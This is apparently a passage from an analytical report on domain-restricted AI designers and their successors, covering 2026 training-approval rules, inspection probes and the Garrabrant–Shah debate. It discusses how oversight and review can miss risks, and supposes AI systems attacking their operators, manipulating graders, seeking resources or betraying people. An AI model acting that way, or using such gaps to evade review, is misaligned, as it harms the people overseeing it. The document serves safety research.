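OpenAI has since moved towards an approval step for training itself. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring all developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because it doubted that developers could yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

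*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, describes a safety procedure for AI training runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and auditors have enough access to check the claims.

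IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports a guideline that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo its effects. If they also traced the architectures and training recipes a model designed, they would have a record of everything it had contributed to its successors.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Reinforcement learning is a late stage at which to restrict what a language model knows about people, because the model learns most of this earlier, when it trains on human text. A developer who wanted to keep a model from learning about people would need approval before that earlier training.

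By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The company also said it considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. This would close off one way for a restricted designer to fetch human text for a successor.

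InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a further proposal on 1 December. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. They did not say how this would be enforced. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. It would be especially misleading for a restricted designer that has never read human writing, because such a system would predict that writing badly and look weak however good its designs were. A successor trained on the web might still reach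 the threshold.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi judged the September guidelines far ahead of existing practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried, among other things, that they rely on listing risks. The simulator is an example of a risk such a list can miss, since a reviewer who has never thought of a simulator as a general learner won't include it. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could extend such rules beyond one company.

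Dissenting reports and vetoes also depend on employees who feel free to object. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. One of the three had co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme. This is their account of a dispute, but an approval process would be much weaker if it were true.

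### What an approver should examine

An approver could test a trained successor or examine its data before training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a simple model of how much tests can prove. Suppose a system passes n tests without a failure, and beforehand every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is then

m / (n + m + 1)

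After 10,000 clean tests, a successor's estimated chance of failing at least once is about 1 per cent over the next 100 uses and about 99 per cent over the next million. The estimate assumes that the uses resemble the tests. A successor that keeps learning from new data breaks that assumption, so its approval should depend mainly on what it will read.

Under this rule, the materials company would submit a short application for each training run, however small, with a list of the data. The run on alloy simulations would pass in minutes. If another team later wanted to train the same network on emails, it would have to apply again, and the approver would see emails on the list without having to understand the network. But if the company publishes the simulator's code, anyone who isn't subject to the rule can train the unrestricted version, given a collection of emails and enough computing power.

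| Remedy | Products it stops | Cost in usefulness | Main way it fails | Evidence | The simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid machine learning as a subject | Architectures and recipes, in part; few datasets | Loses much of statistics if strict | The designer reaches the same methods through permitted mathematics | Filtering experiments on other subjects; *AutoML-Zero* as a warning | Probably gets through as curve fitting |
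| Accept only checkable outputs | All three, if the format is narrow | Excludes most software | A learner fits inside the format | Mathematical results and bit counts | Blocked, but the permitted formula is inaccurate |
| Prevent internal optimization, or make it myopic | None directly; may stop learners inside the designer or successors it launches itself | Limits search and long projects | People build the successor from the designer's answers | Hubinger's arguments | Gets through |
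| Put the restriction into the designer's goals | All three, as far as the designer's choices go | Small for a preference for narrow designs | The designer can't recognize a human model; people can alter the design | Argument; specialized networks already exist for predicting forces | Comes out specialized, until someone changes it |
| Filter each successor's data and require approval | All three, wherever the rule applies | The successor can't do work that requires understanding people | Small runs, outsiders and weak reviews escape the rule | Filtering experiments; early company practice | Approved for alloys and stopped for emails, unless the code leaves the company |

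## Whether domain restriction remains worth pursuing

Domain restriction means confining a powerful AI system to subjects such as physics and mathematics so that it never models people. It is expensive, and it limits only the system it applies to. If someone has to filter and approve every successor's data anyway, developers might ask why they should also restrict the system that designs the successors. Researchers disagreed about the value of domain restriction before they considered successors, and the successor problem makes several of their arguments stronger or weaker.

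### Garrabrant's case for trying

The fullest debate is a conversation, published in 2021, between Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant suggested that an AI system might be able to do superhuman work in science and engineering without modelling people, that such a system might be much easier to make safe, and that its work might be enough to save the world from the dangers of advanced AI. He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, though still too large to ignore. He thought all three were likely enough to be true together that the idea deserved a lot of attention, because nearly all the other safety plans he knew of relied on modelling humans.

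His main reason for expecting domain restriction to improve safety had changed since he and Kumar wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*. He now cared most about which kinds of reasoning an inspector can tell apart. He thought that with 20 years of work on inspection tools, developers might learn to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system models its users to help them or to manipulate them, because either way it would work out what the user believes and how the user will react to a given answer. Developers who forbid all reasoning about people only need to tell it apart from reasoning about physics.

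*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests a partial version of such a test, which is to train a second network to extract a particular kind of information from the first network's internal activity. If the second network fails, the information probably isn't there. Drexler limits the method to systems that aren't trying to hide anything. It can also raise false alarms. Rathi and Radford's classifier could pick out medical text from the internal activity of models that had learned almost no medicine.

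An inspector who applied this test to a restricted designer might find only layers, optimizers and error rates, and would correctly conclude that the designer was not modelling people. Somebody has to run the test again on the successor. It could work there too, and a successor trained on web text should fail it immediately.

An audience member raised a harder case, an AI that reasons about agents in general without knowing that humans exist. Such an AI might attack whatever agent was running it. Garrabrant found this kind of reasoning scary, though less so than reasoning about humans, and worried that an AI might be unable to do anything very powerful without it. Shah thought that anyone who followed Garrabrant's plan should probably forbid it too. The ban would barely hinder an AI working on materials science, but it would stop an AI that designs other AIs from working on any successor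 that is itself an agent, except by blind trial and error.

### Usefulness and competition

Shah had already objected to the strategy in comments on the 2019 post. He counted the bits of information needed to pick out, from all the ways an AI system could behave, a behaviour that people want. Each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose there are about a million candidates, so picking one takes 20 bits, and 12 of those bits concern what humans want. A system with only the other 8 bits still has 4,096 candidates left and no way to choose among them. Shah concluded that the most useful systems will be those with the most information about what humans want, and that they must therefore understand humans well.

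People can supply some of those bits themselves. Engineers who ask for an alloy with a given strength and weight have already expressed what they want in numbers. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted people, or systems that don't model people, to translate useful tasks into this form, but admitted nobody knew how to do this for complex tasks. Shah's objection is therefore strong for a personal assistant but weak for an alloy or for much of AI design, where the targets are often error rates and running times. Designing learners is among the most useful jobs a restricted system could do, but it is also the one that creates the successor problem.

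Shah also doubted that a system could learn to reason well about science in general without learning from people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that the approach can work on a single problem. Shah thought developers would have to run something like evolution to get general reasoning, and learning from humans seemed far easier. Garrabrant replied that a program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself, and that people might be able to put some questions in mathematics and physics into a similar form. He admitted that he didn't know how to get from there to, say, reliable brain-scanning technology.

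Even if the approach worked, developers who allowed their systems to model people would probably build more useful products. In his comments on the 2019 post, Shah could see two situations in which anyone could afford to fall behind in this way:

- The whole world coordinates closely enough to avoid building dangerous systems.
- One developer, or a group with the same aims, makes a sudden leap ahead and uses its AI for a "pivotal act", a step decisive enough to stop others from building dangerous AI.

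He thought the second was particularly unlikely. An AI with no model of people couldn't predict how society would respond to the plan, so humans would have to write the plan themselves and use the AI for one narrow power, such as a new technology. One of the two people who wrote the 2019 post later guessed that the idea didn't catch on because they had offered no viable alternative to the existing plans.

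Christiano was more dismissive in his comment on Arbital's entry about the behaviorist genie. He could imagine the concept mattering one day, but thought it too improbable to work on until researchers "run out of urgent things to think about". He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of efficacy for safety. He thought this would require extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

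The entry describes the genie as one of the few candidates for an AI that is both easier to make safe and capable of changing the world's situation. A reply on the 2019 post adds that the first developers of very capable AI will be short of time and experience, so they have good reason to make their task as easy as possible. On this view, domain restriction is worth pursuing even if it helps only for a while.

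Christiano's second argument is strongest if control of an AI either works or doesn't. If each safety measure has some chance of working, an imperfect one can still be valuable as a backup. A commenter on the 2019 post imagined three measures, each of which would prevent disaster in 60 per cent of accidents. If they fail independently, at least one works with probability

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

If they always fail together, the figure is only 0.6. The commenter was thinking of measures such as confining an AI or making it easy to interrupt, which might still work if an attempt to teach the AI human values failed. Domain restriction could be a useful backup for the same reason.

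A successor trained on human text no longer has domain restriction as a backup. If the designer had three independent safety measures, each with a 40 per cent chance of failing, and the successor has only two, the chance that every measure fails rises from 6.4 to 16 per cent. The developers might not notice this increase if they kept using the figure they had calculated for the designer.

### What human oversight teaches a system

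Shah wanted people to be closely involved in training instead. One method he discussed is iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed. A person answers questions with help from an AI model, and developers then train the model to do what the person and model did together. They repeat this many times, so the model gradually takes on harder questions. People can examine the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer.

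Garrabrant pointed out that people who grade a system's reasoning also reveal information about themselves, which Shah said he hadn't appreciated before the conversation. Shah guessed that such grading might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans as it would have otherwise, though he said he had made the number up. For a sales or marketing system, the increase might be 1 per cent, because it would already know so much about people.

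Developers therefore have to choose between two risks. If nobody grades the system's reasoning, it may learn to think in a way that people can't follow. Grading the reasoning teaches the system about its graders, who may be unable to tell whether it is manipulating them. Garrabrant wouldn't say which risk was larger. He wanted researchers to work on both, because he was dissatisfied with every existing plan and almost nobody was working on AI without human models. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought that, all things considered, amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as a plan based on domain restriction.

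These were personal judgements, and neither man offered measurements. The successor problem somewhat supports Shah's side, because a designer that thinks in unfamiliar ways could produce a successor that people find equally hard to understand. Disco57, a learning rule that nobody can read, is an early example. An overseer who had followed the design process would at least know why each part of the successor was there.

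Shah also expected the balance of risk to change as systems became more capable. He mostly accepted that a science-only system slightly smarter than people would be safer than one that understood them, because it couldn't plan a successful betrayal. He was much more afraid of a science-only system that was vastly smarter. If it had goals, it would probably seek more resources, so it would have reason to study the outside world and the people in it, and it could learn quickly. Hubinger similarly thinks the best possible STEM AIs would likely have goals that put them in conflict with humans. Shah hoped that, with amplification, the system would be genuinely trying to help by the time it was vastly smarter.

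Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on restricted systems forever. He said that human values have to get into the future at some point. Domain restriction gives people more time, so its value depends on how they use it and on what the restricted system produces in the meantime.

### A vulnerable world

People often hope that the first advanced AI will help make the second one safe. Hubinger reviewed 11 proposals and considered STEM AI the only one that couldn't do this. Its safety comes from never thinking about humans, but aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. A STEM AI could, however, produce technology that makes powerful AI much easier to build, without giving people a better idea of how to control it.

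Hubinger compares this to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, where some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing and at coordinating with each other. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. One of his hypothetical examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a source of electricity. A STEM AI would speed up invention without improving anyone's ability to deal with a black ball.

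A better learning algorithm would be especially hard to control. Faster chips also make AI cheaper, but companies need factories to make them, which governments can inspect. An algorithm may fit in a short file. A restricted system asked only for a better simulator could release such an algorithm by accident, and nobody could recall it after publication.

Hubinger's claim that STEM AI can't do alignment work may be slightly too strong. Several of the problems that Soares, Yudkowsky and others have studied are mathematical, such as whether an agent will preserve shutdown behaviour in the machines it builds. An AI restricted to mathematics could perhaps work on those, or on tools for inspecting networks trained on physics. The audience member who asked about agents in general similarly suggested that an AI might need only decision theory to think about AI safety. But such work would require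 the AI to reason about agents, which Shah wanted to forbid under this plan.

The comparison should also include STEM AI's possible benefits. Hubinger thinks its economic gains could easily exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI, and that it might cure major diseases. It might also give its owners a large enough strategic advantage to invest heavily in aligning other systems. He also suggests using it to develop technology that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed software copy of a particular brain), though he is unsure whether this would be possible or helpful.

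Garrabrant used a similar example, which he called silly, to show how science alone could be enough. People would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run a huge tree of simulated humans who consult one another to answer questions. An audience member asked why they would need the tree when they could instead run copies of AI safety researchers for a virtual century in five minutes.

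A brain emulation made with a restricted system's technology would be an unrestricted successor, since it would know about people as a human does. So supporters of domain restriction don't necessarily want it to last through every generation. They plan for people to decide when to end it, and for something else, such as the values of the people scanned, to make the next system safe. If an engineer trains a leftover learning algorithm on a company's emails, the restriction ends before any such safeguard is ready.

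### Automated research without a self-modifying agent

Drexler argues that automated research has no natural role for a single agent that rewrites itself, which is how much of the early writing on AI risk imagined AI would advance. AI research is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, making benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Developers could automate these tasks one at a time until AI technology was improving very quickly, with people describing the tasks and judging the results. This process might produce general-purpose agents, but it wouldn't depend on them. If he is right, a system without any model of people or itself could do much of AI research, so restricted designers are a realistic prospect.

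Drexler isn't very worried about fast progress in basic research. He distinguishes it from the development of applications, which act on the world. A new training algorithm need not affect people directly, so researchers could let automated systems improve such algorithms at full speed. People would set the goals and monitor the results without slowing the automated research.

This boundary is close to the point where a successor learns about people. Basic research supplies architectures and training recipes, and application developers add most of the data about the world. A monitor at the boundary could therefore see each general-purpose learner before anyone trained it on human text. This arrangement works only if one organization controls both sides of the boundary. If researchers publish their algorithms, as they often do, outsiders can develop applications without a monitor. Drexler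 acknowledges that people could use automated AI development to build dangerous agents, and says that his approach reduces the problem of controlling them but does not solve it.

He also argues that developers can keep a system to a narrow task without narrowing its knowledge of the world, and that a translation system is better for knowing a great deal. This approach would avoid most of the drawback that Shah and Christiano complained about. It would also give up Garrabrant's easy distinction, because inspectors would expect a translation system to model people and would have to judge what the models were for.

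### An AI that knows about people but has no goals

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a different kind of restricted system, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system could know a great deal about people, because its safety would come from its lack of agency.

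Bengio and his co-authors suggested three uses for Scientist AI. It could speed up research. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high. It could also help researchers work out whether and how they could safely build more powerful systems.

The last of these is the job Hubinger says STEM AI can't do. Someone could show a Scientist AI the design for a general learner and ask how likely the learner is to end up modelling or manipulating people, whereas a STEM AI couldn't understand the question.

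The Scientist AI's restriction wouldn't carry over to a successor either. If someone asks it for the best design for an autonomous agent, an accurate answer is a blueprint for a system with goals. A user could even create an agent without a new design, by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. So access to the system would still need controls. Unlike STEM AI, it could warn people about what they were building, but this would help only if its predictions were accurate and people listened. The 2025 proposal was mostly theoretical, so it offers no evidence that either condition would hold.

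### How much risk a restricted designer adds

Companies already train general systems on human text, so one could argue that a restricted designer matters only if it makes a dangerous system arrive sooner or makes that system more capable.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the designer's ideas reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of k, and that the computation developers can afford doubles every d months. They then reach that capability earlier by

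s = d × log₂ k

If d is 6 months, a saving of 2 per cent (k ≈ 1.02) brings the system forward by about 5 days. A twofold saving, such as Primer's over a Transformer that people had already improved, brings it forward by 6 months, and a hundredfold saving by more than three years. These figures are too high if other researchers would soon have found the same idea.

The argument is convincing when many companies are competing to build general systems and the restricted designer makes ordinary improvements. The companies' AI systems can read the whole scientific literature, including researchers' discussions of each other's work, so a restricted designer would seldom be the first to find an improvement. In those conditions, a materials-science company that accidentally creates a general learner adds very little to the danger.

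A restricted designer could add nearly all of the risk under an agreed halt on general systems. Governments that wanted to keep the scientific benefits of AI might exempt restricted systems because they look safe. Suppose that a dangerous general system needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations with known designs, and that the agreement allows training runs of up to 10²⁵. Without better designs, nobody who obeys the limit can build the dangerous system, however long they wait, because the computation they can use has stopped growing. If an exempt laboratory's system then finds a design that needs a quarter of the computation, anyone can build the dangerous system within the limit. To prevent this, the halt would have to cover small training runs on human data as well as large ones, or control the designs that exempt systems produce.

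The argument also fails when one developer is far ahead of its rivals and uses restricted systems as a precaution. Its designs might be years better than theirs, so a single leak could give all of them a large jump at once. A restricted system might also discover a way of learning that human researchers and language models would have missed for a long time. The searches that produced Primer, Lion and Composer's layout found nothing like that, but they were tiny compared with the systems in the proposals.

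Small contributions can also add up. Ten developers might each halve the computation required for a dangerous system, and each might reason that bringing it six months closer makes little difference. If the savings combined fully, they would reduce the computation required by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the system would arrive five years early.

Supporters of domain restriction can't rely much on the argument that a restricted designer adds little risk, because that argument is weakest under the conditions their strategy needs. Shah thought domain restriction would be feasible for developers if the world coordinated closely or if one developer had a commanding lead. In both situations few others, if any, would be building comparable general systems, so a restricted designer's contribution to the risk would matter most. Under ordinary competition its contribution would usually be small,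 but Christiano expected that hardly anyone would then accept the restriction.

His prediction is less plausible for work that never required a model of people. A company that predicts protein shapes or designs alloys loses little by leaving conversations out of its training data, and it may well do so just to save money. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, although he thought this had little to do with technical safety research. In scientific and engineering work of this kind, developers could adopt domain restriction without waiting for their competitors to agree, as long as they also checked what the systems designed by their AI could learn from other data.
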